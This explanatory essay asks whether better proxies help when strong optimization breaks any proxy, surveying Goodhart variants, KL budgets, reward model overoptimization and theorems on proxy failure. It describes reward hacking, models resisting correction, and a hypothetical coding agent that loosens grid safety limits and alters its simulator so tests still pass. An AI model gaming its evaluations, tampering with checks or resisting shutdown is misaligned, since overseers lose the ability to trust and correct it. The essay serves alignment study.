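# Do better proxies matter if strong enough optimization breaks any proxy?

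## The question, the two positions and the terms they use

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something that people want but cannot easily measure. Schooling is a familiar example. Parents and governments want children to be well educated, but nobody can observe education directly across thousands of schools, so authorities collect test scores. A school under pressure to raise its scores will often begin by teaching better, which does raise them. If the pressure continues, those gains run out, and rehearsing old papers raises scores more than teaching the subject does. Scores keep rising throughout, but the children's learning improves at first, then levels off and declines.

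This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once someone makes it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) traces the name to the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The paper adds that Campbell's law, a similar warning about the corruption of social indicators, arguably came first.

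AI developers meet the same problem when they want a language model to give good answers. Checking answers carefully takes people a long time, so developers collect people's comparisons of pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and use its predictions as a score. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes this second model, the reward model, as a proxy for goals such as helpfulness and factual accuracy. The true objective is what the designers or users want, whether or not anyone can measure it. Here it is the quality of the answers.

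Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, traced the resulting curve by using a larger reward model in place of the true objective. The larger model's score, called the gold reward, rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. The peak is the turning point. Overoptimization is the range beyond it, where more optimization raises the proxy score but lowers the true objective. Reward hacking is the behaviour that produces such scores, in which the system does well on the proxy by doing things the true objective does not favour.

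AI safety researchers draw two lessons from the curve. One is that if enough optimization breaks any proxy, a better proxy may only delay the failure, so safety has to come from limiting the optimization. The other is that the delay may be what makes a better proxy worth having, since it lets people get more out of the system before they have to stop optimizing.

### How much optimization

Both lessons depend on amounts, so researchers need a unit. They start from the base policy, which is the model's behaviour before anyone optimizes it against the proxy. For a given question, that behaviour is a probability distribution over answers. KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) measures how far the optimized policy π has moved from the base policy π₀:

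KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log [π(x) / π₀(x)]

The sum runs over all possible answers x. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π concentrates on answers that the base policy rarely gives. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. For example, a procedure that draws answers from the base policy until one is in the best 1% by proxy score has a divergence of −log 0.01, or about 4.6 nats.

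The simplest way to optimize against a proxy is best-of-n: draw n answers from the base policy and keep the one with the highest proxy score. This is roughly like choosing from the top 1/n of answers, which suggests a divergence of log n. The exact figure is slightly lower:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the formula by replacing each answer's proxy score with its rank u, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) among the base policy's answers. Ordinary answers have ranks spread evenly over that interval, while the highest of n ranks has density nuⁿ⁻¹. Putting this density into the definition of KL gives the integral of nuⁿ⁻¹ log(nuⁿ⁻¹) from 0 to 1, which works out to the formula. The formula is exact only if the base policy never gives the same answer twice, and it overstates the divergence for a model that often repeats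 itself.

Best-of-4 comes to about 0.6 nats, best-of-64 to 3.2 and best-of-1,000 to 5.9. Because this growth is logarithmic, the number of draws needed rises quickly, and developers who want more optimization turn to reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself step by step towards higher scores. In tasks such as summarization, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need some 60,000 draws per question to reach 10 nats.

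KL divergence is an imperfect measure of how much a model has been optimized. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable improvement. A model can drift in ways that increase KL without affecting the proxy or the true objective. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while barely increasing KL. The measure works for comparing runs of one method, but ten nats represents a different amount of optimization in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n.

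### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. The pupil with the highest mark in the country is probably very able and probably also had a lucky day, so on average her ability is somewhat lower than her mark suggests. Gao and colleagues calculate the shortfall for a simple case in which the proxy equals the true objective X plus independent error Z, and X and Z are normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then adds, on average, Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) points of the true objective. With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. Every inexact proxy has this problem. But the fraction is always positive, so in this simple case more optimization always helps, and noise of this kind cannot explain why the true objective would start to fall as optimization increases.

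The downturn needs another explanation, and Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to *extremal* failure, in which optimization pushes the system into conditions where the earlier relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Suppose that in nearly all the pairs people compared, the longer answer was the better one. The reward model learns to favour length, and the optimized policy produces answers so long that further length adds nothing. In related experiments, the same researchers had seen very long answers where short ones would have been better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls extremal failure especially worrying because an optimizer's behaviour can change sharply from one context to another with little or no warning.

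In *causal* failure, acting on the proxy changes its relationship to the goal. For example, a company might use an accurate model of wind speeds to choose sites for windmills. If it builds enough of them in one place, they slow the wind and the model stops being accurate there, even though it was accurate when the company chose the site.

*Adversarial* failure requires a second party with its own goals. The usual example, possibly a legend, is the bounty that British authorities in colonial India offered for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. In AI, the second party could be the model. Gao and colleagues thought the GPT-3 models in their experiments were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that can.

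Reducing noise directly addresses regressional failure, and widening the training data directly addresses extremal failure. Both help less against an opponent who studies the new proxy as carefully as the old one, which is one reason people who worry most about very capable systems tend to expect less from better proxies.

### The case for restraint

Restraint means any deliberate limit on optimization, such as stopping early, penalizing divergence from the base policy or capping what a system can do. The case for it goes back to the idea that human value is fragile. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) credits this use of "fragile" to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in 2009 that a world optimized for a slightly altered version of human values could be worthless when judged by the original values.

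Maier, Maier and David give perhaps the most complete recent version of the argument in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025). They say training never produces a model that exactly satisfies its objective, because models have finite capacity, data are finite and the search for the best model stops short. The objective is also an inexact translation of what the developers meant, so some gap between intention and behaviour is certain. Without a mathematical description of that gap, they argue, nobody can tell whether it is harmless or will lead to collapse under strong optimization, or locate the breaking point in advance. They expect the collapse of general-purpose systems that act on their own to include resistance to correction, which would make it irreversible. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization.

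Others propose different limits on optimization. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, favours what he calls chill optimization, which means pursuing the best available proxy, stopping when things start getting worse, and looking for a better one. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q. Human oversight is another limit, since someone has to notice when things get worse and be able to act on it.

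Gordon Worley argues in *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* that any scheme that optimizes for something observable will fail in the limit. He is also sceptical of quantilizers, because mild optimization weakens the bias towards overestimated options without removing it, and very mild optimization may do little better than choosing at random.

### The case for better proxies

In practice, optimization stops short of the limit, because training runs end and n is finite. On the proxy-quality view, a better proxy matters because it lets people obtain more of the true objective before the turning point. For example, OpenAI wrote that it hoped to get well past 10 nats with better reward models and better reinforcement learning. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives a formula in which achievable performance grows roughly as the square root of log M or K,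 whichever is smaller, where M is the number of human comparisons and K is the divergence budget in nats. Once K exceeds log M, only more comparisons help, and doubling the useful budget requires squaring their number.

A reply to Worley in the same discussion makes the point without mathematics. Goodhart's curse applies to buying apples at the grocery store, but nobody expects that to end in catastrophe. Showing that a proxy is imperfect does not show that the imperfection matters at the level of optimization in question. Some designs also leave more room for correction than others.

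Optimization keeps getting stronger, which is a difficulty for this view. A more capable system can find ways to raise the proxy alone, where a weaker one could raise it only by also raising the true objective, so an error that was tolerable last year may not be tolerable next year. Defenders have to rely on proxies improving at least as fast as optimization does, perhaps because more capable models also learn human preferences more accurately.

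The two positions are more compatible than they first appear. In *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson state the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, "pursued to the extreme", will end in human extinction. They present this as a claim about the limit, not as a forecast or a quantitative law relating the dangerous amount of optimization to the choice of goal. Someone who favours better proxies can accept that claim. Someone who favours restraint can agree that a better proxy moves the turning point, where further optimization starts to do harm, and may even need a better proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent with an imperfect proxy brings about catastrophe, but also that some proxies beat the status quo if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough. The two sides still disagree about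 whether developers can locate the turning point before they pass it, and whether proxies will improve faster than the pressure on them grows.

### Four meanings of "breaks"

People on both sides use "break" for at least four different outcomes. An example from Neth distinguishes three of them. Suppose that only happiness (x) and beauty (y) matter, that the true objective is x + y, and that limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with neither quantity below zero. The best attainable state has x and y both near 3.32, for a total of about 6.6. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Maximizing the proxy gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of about 4.25.

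The result is *less than the best possible*, so in that sense the proxy has plainly broken. Whether it has done more damage depends on the starting point. From x = y = 2, a total of 4, an optimizer that first uses up the spare resources raises the total to 6. It then trades beauty for ever smaller gains in happiness until the total falls to 4.25, which is *past its peak* but still slightly better than doing nothing. From x = y = 3, a total of 6, the same process ends *worse than the starting point*. The fourth meaning of "broken" is *catastrophe*, a loss so large or so permanent that no earlier gain makes up for it.

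Arguments often establish a claim under a weaker meaning and then treat it as established under a stronger one. When regressional noise is normally distributed, optimizing the proxy gives a result below the best possible, but nothing worse. *Constructing Goodhart* observes that it is surprisingly hard to build a simple model in which pursuing a nearly correct proxy does worse than not optimizing at all. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) similarly distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimizing is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. It proves that which law applies depends on how common extreme errors in the proxy are. It is therefore important to check which of the four meanings each theorem or experiment establishes.

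The question arises most clearly when someone proposes to replace measured outcomes with what people would endorse on reflection, given more information and time to think. *Why Agent Foundations?*, an essay quoted in *Don't want Goodhart?*, points out that what looks good to a person usually is good, until someone optimizes hard for looks and produces food that photographs beautifully and tastes mediocre. Reflective endorsement is meant to fix this problem, but nobody can observe it directly, so any system that pursues it will work from an estimate, which is also a proxy. The replacement may look like no progress if every proxy eventually fails, but it could be a large improvement if what matters is how far a system can optimize before the true objective starts to decline.

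## Proofs that a fixed proxy fails under enough optimization

The best-known proof that a fixed proxy eventually fails relies on limited resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of features that people value. More of any feature is better, but all of them draw on the same fixed supply of resources, so whatever goes to one is unavailable to the others. Each feature also has a minimum value. People cannot write down everything they care about, so they give an AI system a proxy that depends on only some of the features. The system then changes the world in small steps until the proxy is as high as possible.

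Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers build their proxy from revenue and engagement quality alone. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated this system, true value rose, levelled off and then fell below its starting level. Proxies built from every other pair gave the same result.

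### Why the omitted features fall to their floors

Suppose the system settles on a final state in which an omitted feature, say community well-being, is still above its floor. Lowering that feature slightly frees some resources without changing the proxy, which does not depend on it. The system can then raise the proxy by spending those resources on advertising revenue. The original state therefore did not have the highest possible proxy score, so the system would not have settled there. The same argument applies to every omitted feature, so all of them are at their floors in the final state.

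The proof holds however the system searches. Neth adds that it covers proxies that are only correlated with the goal. Suppose people care only about x but optimize y, because the two usually rise together. If both draw on the same resources, maximizing y reduces x to its minimum, and the correlation that made y a good proxy disappears.

Proxies that all sacrifice their omitted features can still lead to very different totals. Suppose no feature of the website can fall below zero. Maximizing a proxy that covers one of the four features then gives a total of 10, with the other three at zero. Covering two features gives 14.1, or about 7.1 for each, and covering three gives 17.3. Covering all four gives the best possible total, 20, with each feature at 5. In this example, better coverage leaves people better off even with unlimited optimization. The two-feature proxy makes them worse off than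 they were at the start only if the website's initial total was above 14.1.

### When this does harm

Driving a feature to its minimum is not always bad. Neth gives a case in which true value is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and x + y cannot exceed 5. Making x as small as possible and y as large as possible maximizes both the proxy and true value. A proof of harm therefore needs a further assumption about how much the omitted features matter.

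Neth's example of happiness (x) and beauty (y), in which resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and the proxy is happiness alone, shows how the harm builds up. Once the system has used up all its resources, it can gain happiness only by giving up beauty, and the price keeps rising:

| Happiness (x) | Beauty (y) | True value | Beauty lost per extra unit of happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 1 |
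| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 | 4 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 | 9 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 19 |
| 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 | about 20,000 |

Neth sets the floor at zero, so the process stops at the fourth row, which leaves people who began at x = y = 3 worse off and people who began at x = y = 2 slightly better off. The last row is possible only if beauty can fall far below zero. In that case, the system gives up ten units of beauty for less than a tenth of a unit of happiness.

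Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of that last row under a condition called compactness. Ignoring the floors, consider all the states that the available resources allow and that have at least some chosen level of true value. Compactness holds if this set is closed and bounded for every level. Bounded means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that either requires too many resources or is worth less than the chosen level. Diminishing returns tend to produce this situation. Under compactness, if the floor of any one omitted feature is low enough, full optimization pushes true value below the chosen level. They also prove the converse, that without compactness some proxies avoid this outcome.

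The main step of the proof starts from the feasible state with the highest proxy score among those worth at least the chosen level. Compactness ensures that such a state exists. Moving resources from an omitted feature to one in the proxy produces a state with a higher score. A system that keeps raising the proxy score must therefore eventually exceed the starting state's score, and every feasible state above that score is worth less than the chosen level.

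Neth has two objections to compactness. First, the theorem is conditional on low floors, and actual floors may not be low enough. The happiness and beauty example satisfies compactness, yet people who start at x = y = 2 end up better off. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, read the theorem similarly: an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if an arbitrarily bad region exists. Second, compactness excludes any true objective with a worst possible value. If nothing can be worse than, say, −100, then every feasible state is worth at least −100, and without the floors the set of those states is unbounded. But a proxy can still fail when the true objective has a worst possible value. Passing x + y through an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 violates compactness, and maximizing happiness alone still leads to the same poor corner.

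Neth replaces compactness with two conditions that match weaker meanings of "breaks". *Minimal Balance* holds if every state that maximizes true value keeps at least one omitted feature above its floor. Maximizing the proxy puts every omitted feature at its floor, so the result is worse than the best possible state. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its floor today and every state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy then makes things worse than they are today. In the example, no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, so Actual Balance holds for people who start with a total of 6 and fails for people who start with a total of 4.

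These conditions are easier to accept than compactness, and Neth defends Actual Balance by arguing that the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded. But once the omitted features are known to fall to their floors, Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. Whether it holds for a particular proxy depends on what the proxy leaves out. Suppose beauty mattered only a tenth as much as happiness, so that true value were x + 0.1y. Maximizing happiness without limit would then give a true value of 4.25, even though the proxy omits beauty. That is better than the 3.3 from a start at x = y = 3, and almost as good as the best possible value of 4.27.

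### Proxies that include everything but get the weights wrong

A proxy can also include every feature but weight them wrongly. In the happiness and beauty example, a proxy of 3x + y gives happiness three times the weight it should have. Maximizing it leads to x ≈ 3.91 and y ≈ 2.32, for a total of 6.23. This total is much closer to the best possible 6.64 than the 4.25 reached by leaving beauty out, and it is higher than at both of Neth's starting points. Beauty falls to zero only once the weight on happiness is 19 times too high.

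Larger errors of this kind can be disastrous. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* covers proxies that have the right features but the wrong trade-offs between them. It proves that if the feasible states are bounded and people place a low enough value on at least one state that such proxies can select, then at least one of these proxies leads to a catastrophic state. The proof does not show that an ordinary error in the weights would do so.

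Small errors matter more when a proxy rewards a means as though it were an end. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can stay at an intermediate goal or go on to the final goal, which gives a much larger reward but is followed by a long period without reward. If the proxy gives even a small reward for being at the intermediate goal, the agent gets a higher average proxy reward by staying there permanently. The error is small in any single state, but the agent collects the mistaken reward at every step, so the size of a proxy's error on individual outcomes can be a poor guide to the harm it does over a long period.

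Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, consider an AI system that responds partly to its evaluation and partly to the true objective. It divides a fixed amount of effort among several aspects of quality, only some of which the evaluation covers. They prove that the system still puts less effort into the uncovered aspects than would give the best result. The argument adapts a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about employees who neglect the parts of a job that nobody measures.

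Wang and Huang describe the distortion as inevitable, but it can be small. Suppose quality has two equally important aspects, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only one of them, at its correct weight. If the system is motivated equally by the evaluation and the true objective, it puts 80% of its effort into the measured aspect, and total quality is about 5% below the best possible. If it is motivated only by the evaluation, it puts all its effort into the measured aspect, and the loss is 29%. The theorem includes no starting point for comparison, so it cannot show that people would have done better without the system.

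Their proof also assumes that an evaluation always has fewer dimensions than the quality it measures. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that this compression alone does not make reward hacking certain, since a single number can rank the possible answers to a particular task perfectly. Reward hacking happens when the score leaves out or misjudges something important and the optimizer can exploit the error.

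Wang and Huang's argument is more worrying for AI systems that use many tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need separate checking. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 aspects of quality to check, and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A developer who can run only five checks per tool covers up to 91% of those aspects with 10 tools, but at most 10% with 100. These counts don't measure how much each aspect matters, but they suggest that a proxy can become less complete as the system it evaluates becomes more capable.

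### Changing the proxy before it fails

All these proofs assume a fixed proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study what people can gain by limiting side effects or by replacing the proxy as conditions change. If the system holds every omitted feature constant, and the proxy values the remaining features correctly, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value. In Neth's example, a system that starts from x = y = 3 and leaves beauty alone can raise happiness to 3.58, for a total of 6.58, nearly the best possible. But it is hard to build a system that leaves alone things nobody has listed.

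Suppose instead that people can check on the system at regular intervals and either switch it off or give it a new proxy. This doesn't help in the worst case, because the system might destroy much of a feature the proxy omits, for a tiny gain in the proxy, before anyone can react. The best guaranteed result therefore comes from switching it off immediately.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result by assuming that the system wastes nothing, so it reduces an omitted feature only when doing so lets it increase the proxy. People then build the proxy from the features with the highest *sensitivity*, meaning those that currently add the most true value per unit of resources. Near the current state, any change that increases this proxy also increases true value. Farther away, the ranking of features by sensitivity may change, so people have to update the proxy before the system gets there.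 The guarantee holds only if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to respond and does not interfere with their updates.

Updating the proxy repeatedly and holding the features outside it constant can together lead to the best state. At each step, people give the system a proxy made of the most and the least sensitive features and have it hold all the others constant. The system then moves resources from where they do little good to where they do the most, until no transfer helps. To prove this, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell still assume compactness and also assume that returns never increase.

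Neth objects that people who could carry out this scheme would have little need for a proxy. They would have to be able to measure every feature, since any of them might become the most or least sensitive, and know how much each one contributes to true value.

Neth's alternative, chill optimization, requires only that people can tell when true value starts to fall, so they can stop and change the proxy. In the happiness and beauty example, a system that starts at x = y = 2 reaches x = 4 and y = 2 before true value begins to fall. People then stop the system and make beauty the new proxy. Each added unit of beauty now reduces happiness by only a quarter of a unit, and the total rises to 6.64 before it falls again.

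All damage in this model is reversible, so people who react late, when beauty is already down to 1, can still recover by changing the proxy. Real damage is often irreversible. Neth also accepts that people may not notice a decline in something they cannot measure, that harm may appear only after a delay, and that a decline may have another cause, such as a natural disaster. True value might start falling at once, so chill optimization does not guarantee an improvement on the starting point. It requires people to detect when true value falls, which is easier than measuring it but still difficult, and it depends on a system that lets people switch it off.

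### How much information a safe proxy needs

The resource models show what happens when a proxy leaves something out, but not how much people would have to include to make it safe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy, addresses that question for consequentialist objectives, which reward outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. The designer supplies a proxy, and the agent learns how its environment works, then chooses the course of action with the highest expected proxy reward.

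Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. *Contemporary value* is the best average result available to an agent that knows nothing about its environment or what people want. For instance, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie on the floor, which is useless but harmless. *Primordial value* is the best average result of an agent that fully understands its environment but pursues a goal unrelated to what people want. A superintelligent robot that maximized the output of an untrained network might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. In the cases they focus on, primordial value is close to zero and contemporary value is well above it. They call a result catastrophic if its expected value falls below a safety threshold between the two.

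Their central theorem sets a minimum on the information that a proxy must carry if a perfectly capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × KL(t‖b)

Here t is the safety threshold and b is a baseline equal to primordial value plus half its standard deviation. The KL term is the divergence, in bits, between two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities t and b. It reflects how much information a designer must convey to pick out a safe outcome when most outcomes are unsafe. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The attainability p is the highest of these chances.

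Attainability matters because the designer writes the proxy without knowing which outcomes will be possible. If every outcome is randomly assigned to one of a million groups, and only one group will turn out to be attainable, the agent will choose the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest. To make the agent safe, the designer must ensure that the top-ranked outcome is safe in enough of the groups, which takes separate information for each one. The factor 1/p is the number of groups.

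With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the KL term is about 2.33 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. A person's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, a large but feasible labelling project. If p is one in a trillion, the proxy needs a million times more information, about 290 gigabytes, or nearly 300 comparisons from every person alive. A proxy could exceed these minimums and still be unsafe.

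The baseline matters much less than attainability. Lowering the baseline from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the KL term only from 2.3 bits to about 9. Whether the theorem describes a practical obstacle therefore depends mainly on attainability, which nobody has measured for a real AI system.

Marklund and colleagues consider a coding agent that maintains an electricity company's software and is rewarded by its proxy for preventing outages and passing simulation tests. The agent could reduce outages by loosening the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. This would put the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could patch this flaw once someone had found it, but could not list every such flaw in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome, as all the agent's future observations,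 might take terabytes, and that a plan for all contingencies might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

This estimate is less convincing than the theorem, because the KL term reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. Describing an outcome completely can take terabytes, but the number of bits needed to pick out any safe outcome depends only on how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in a thousand were safe, about 10 bits would be enough.

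### Testing the assumptions behind the information bound

The theorem assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning how people feel about one outcome provides no information about how they feel about any other. But people tend to feel similarly about similar outcomes. Someone who objects to a blackout on Monday will also object to one on Tuesday, and a reward model is useful largely because it can learn such patterns.

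Marklund and colleagues partly relax this assumption in a second theorem. They divide outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and rewards are independent across cells. The agent can then generalize perfectly within a cell, but still not between cells. The formula is the same, except that p is now the chance of reaching the most attainable cell, which is at least as high as the chance of reaching any single outcome in it.

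How much this helps depends on how attainability varies within a cell. The paper argues that it may not help at all, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable or unattainable together, so reaching the cell is no easier than reaching one outcome in it. But suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is then 63%, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to about 4. Real environments presumably lie between these extremes. The range is so wide that we can't use the theorem to determine how much information a practical proxy needs without estimating how attainable outcomes cluster.

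Both theorems also assume that what people want is independent of which outcomes are attainable, and that the agent knows its environment and finds the exact maximum of the proxy. Developers do not build such agents. They often stop training early and deploy a model whose parameters no longer change, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when such a system is safe. Their results also do not cover objectives that score actions directly, such as rewarding a system for imitating people, but a system that only imitates people cannot easily discover a cure that no person knows how to find.

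The assumption that the designer fixes the proxy in advance is the easiest to drop, because developers already update proxies during training. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a method that alternates between improving the reward model and improving the policy, with a simulator in place of the people who choose between answers. Its performance held up, but earlier methods that also updated the reward model collapsed after some number of training batches, so updating alone was not enough. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that a method for correcting a faulty reward function achieved higher true reward than the early results of standard online preference learning in every test environment except traffic control. Neither result shows that updating prevents the failure described in the theorem, since neither involved a perfect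 maximizer. They do show that designers can supply some of the information after training begins, and Marklund and colleagues name continual updating as a possible solution.

The central theorem shows that perfectly maximizing a proxy with too little information leads to an expected result below the threshold. Which of the four meanings of "breaks" applies depends on the threshold. If it equals contemporary value, the expected result is worse than the starting point, and if it is much lower, the result can be catastrophic in the ordinary sense. How bad the result can be depends on the gap between the two baselines, which Marklund and colleagues assume and support with examples but do not prove.

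### A weak proxy can still help under light optimization

Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, a result that favours better proxies. However little information a designer can convey, some proxy within that limit, combined with some positive amount of optimization, gives a better expected result than contemporary value. They assume a finite number of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in true value once people know the environment and the true reward.

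The proof begins with an agent that chooses at random among the best uninformed policies. Optimization then shifts probability towards policies with higher proxy scores. It multiplies each policy's original probability by e^(λ × proxy score), where λ is the optimization pressure, and rescales the results to add up to one. At λ = 0 the proxy has no effect, and as λ grows the agent comes closer to always choosing the policy with the highest proxy score.

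For the proxy, they take a small multiple k of the true reward and add random noise that is independent of it. Making k small enough keeps the information below any chosen limit. Because the noise is unrelated to the true reward, its effects cancel on average for very small values of λ, and only the signal remains. The expected true value initially rises at a rate equal to

k × (average variance of true value among the starting policies)

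This is positive whenever the starting policies differ, so a sufficiently gentle push must help.

The guaranteed gain can be tiny. Suppose the agent starts with two equally likely policies, worth 0.4 and 0.6, and k is 0.1. The variance is 0.01, so true value at first rises by only 0.001 per unit of optimization pressure. By the same formula, light optimization gains more if the proxy tracks the true reward more strongly or if the starting policies vary more in true value.

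The theorem guarantees only that at least one suitable proxy exists. Other weak proxies may not help, and one that tends to rank worse policies higher lowers true value as soon as optimization begins. The theorem also gives no formula for the best amount of optimization, or for the point at which true value falls back to its starting level. Still, it shows that the information bound doesn't make a proxy useless just because the proxy fails under perfect optimization.

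### What the proofs leave open about timing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems and Neth's theorems describe where optimization ends up, but the end state does not determine when the decline begins. In the happiness and beauty example, a system that starts at x = y = 2 can double happiness before it does any harm, while one that starts at x = 4 and y = 2 does harm immediately. Both end at 4.25. A system that cuts beauty while it still has spare resources will also do harm earlier than one that uses them up first.

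Neth acknowledges this limit, quoting Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, and notes that any claim about speed needs stronger assumptions about how the optimizer moves. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) makes such assumptions about selecting among a model's answers and proves that true reward then changes direction at most once as optimization increases. This helps in searching for any turning point, but finding it still requires knowing how the proxy's errors are distributed among the highest-scoring answers.

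## Proofs that the result depends on the proxy's errors

A proxy can score every answer wrongly and still do no harm. If a reward model gives every answer five points too many, it still ranks them correctly, so best-of-n picks the answer that scores highest on the true objective. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* uses a constant error of this kind to show that a wrong score need not cause any decline. Doubling every score, or any other distortion that keeps the answers in order, also leaves the choice unchanged.

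A proxy that ranks outcomes correctly can still lead a system to choose the worse gamble. If three outcomes are worth 0, 6 and 10, a certain 6 is better than an even chance of 0 or 10, which is worth 5 on average. A proxy that squares these values keeps them in order, but it gives the gamble an average score of 50 and the certain outcome 36.

### How much of a noisy gain is real

Random noise changes choices even when the outcomes are certain, because the option with the highest score often got there partly by luck. In *How Much Do You Believe Your Results?*, Eric Neyman (2023) imagines a government agency that runs 2,000 trials of health programmes. Each programme has a true quality X, and its trial gives a score P = X + Z, where Z is noise unrelated to X. X and Z are both normally distributed with mean zero.

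The best estimate of X is then a fixed share s of the score. We can find s by working out the average of X × P in two ways. Because the noise is unrelated to quality, the average of X × (X + Z) is simply Var(X). Replacing X with its estimate, sP, gives s times the average of P², which is s × [Var(X) + Var(Z)]. These must be equal, so:

s = Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)]

Gao and colleagues give this fraction for reward models, and they prove that it is also roughly right for other kinds of noise that stay within a narrow range. The fraction is one half when the two variances are equal, one quarter when the noise variance is three times the other, and one tenth when it is nine times the other.

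Picking the top scorer gets √s of the gain from picking by true quality. That is 71%, 50% and 32% in the three cases, which is higher than the shares themselves. In this model, a better proxy helps at every level of optimization, and there is never a reason to stop optimizing.

This changes if some trials are much noisier than others and nobody knows which. In one of Neyman's examples, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in half of the trials and 3 in the rest. A score of 2.5 then implies an expected quality of 0.64, but a score of 4.5 implies only 0.52, because a score that high probably came from a noisy trial. When Neyman let the noise level vary more widely, expected quality peaked at 0.57, for a score of about 2.8, and stayed below that for all higher scores. If the agency knew how noisy each trial was, it could discount each score by the right share, and a higher adjusted score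 would again mean a better programme.

### Light and heavy tails

The outcome in these examples depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, and light-tailed otherwise. The normal distribution is light-tailed. Of its values more than 4 standard deviations above average, fewer than 1 in 100 are more than 5 above. Under a heavy-tailed power law in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, about half of the values above 4 are also above 5.

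Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a system that keeps only answers whose proxy score passes a rising threshold. They assume that the proxy's error is independent of the true value. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, expected true value grows without limit as the threshold rises, because a very high score usually takes both a good answer and a favorable error. If the error is heavy-tailed and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, expected true value returns to the base policy's average, because a very high score almost always comes from an enormous error.

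Kwa and colleagues call this second outcome catastrophic, but it means only that all the gain disappears. With independent error, selecting by threshold can't do worse than that. A better answer always has a better chance of passing, so passing is never evidence that an answer is bad.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang track expected true value as optimization increases, assuming true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential error, which lies on the border between light and heavy tails, expected true value rises and then levels off, at about 0.99 if the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the true value's. This is their weak Goodhart's law. In their strong law, which applies to power-law error, expected true value rises and then falls back to 0.5, the average without any optimization, so it ends below its peak but no lower than where it started.

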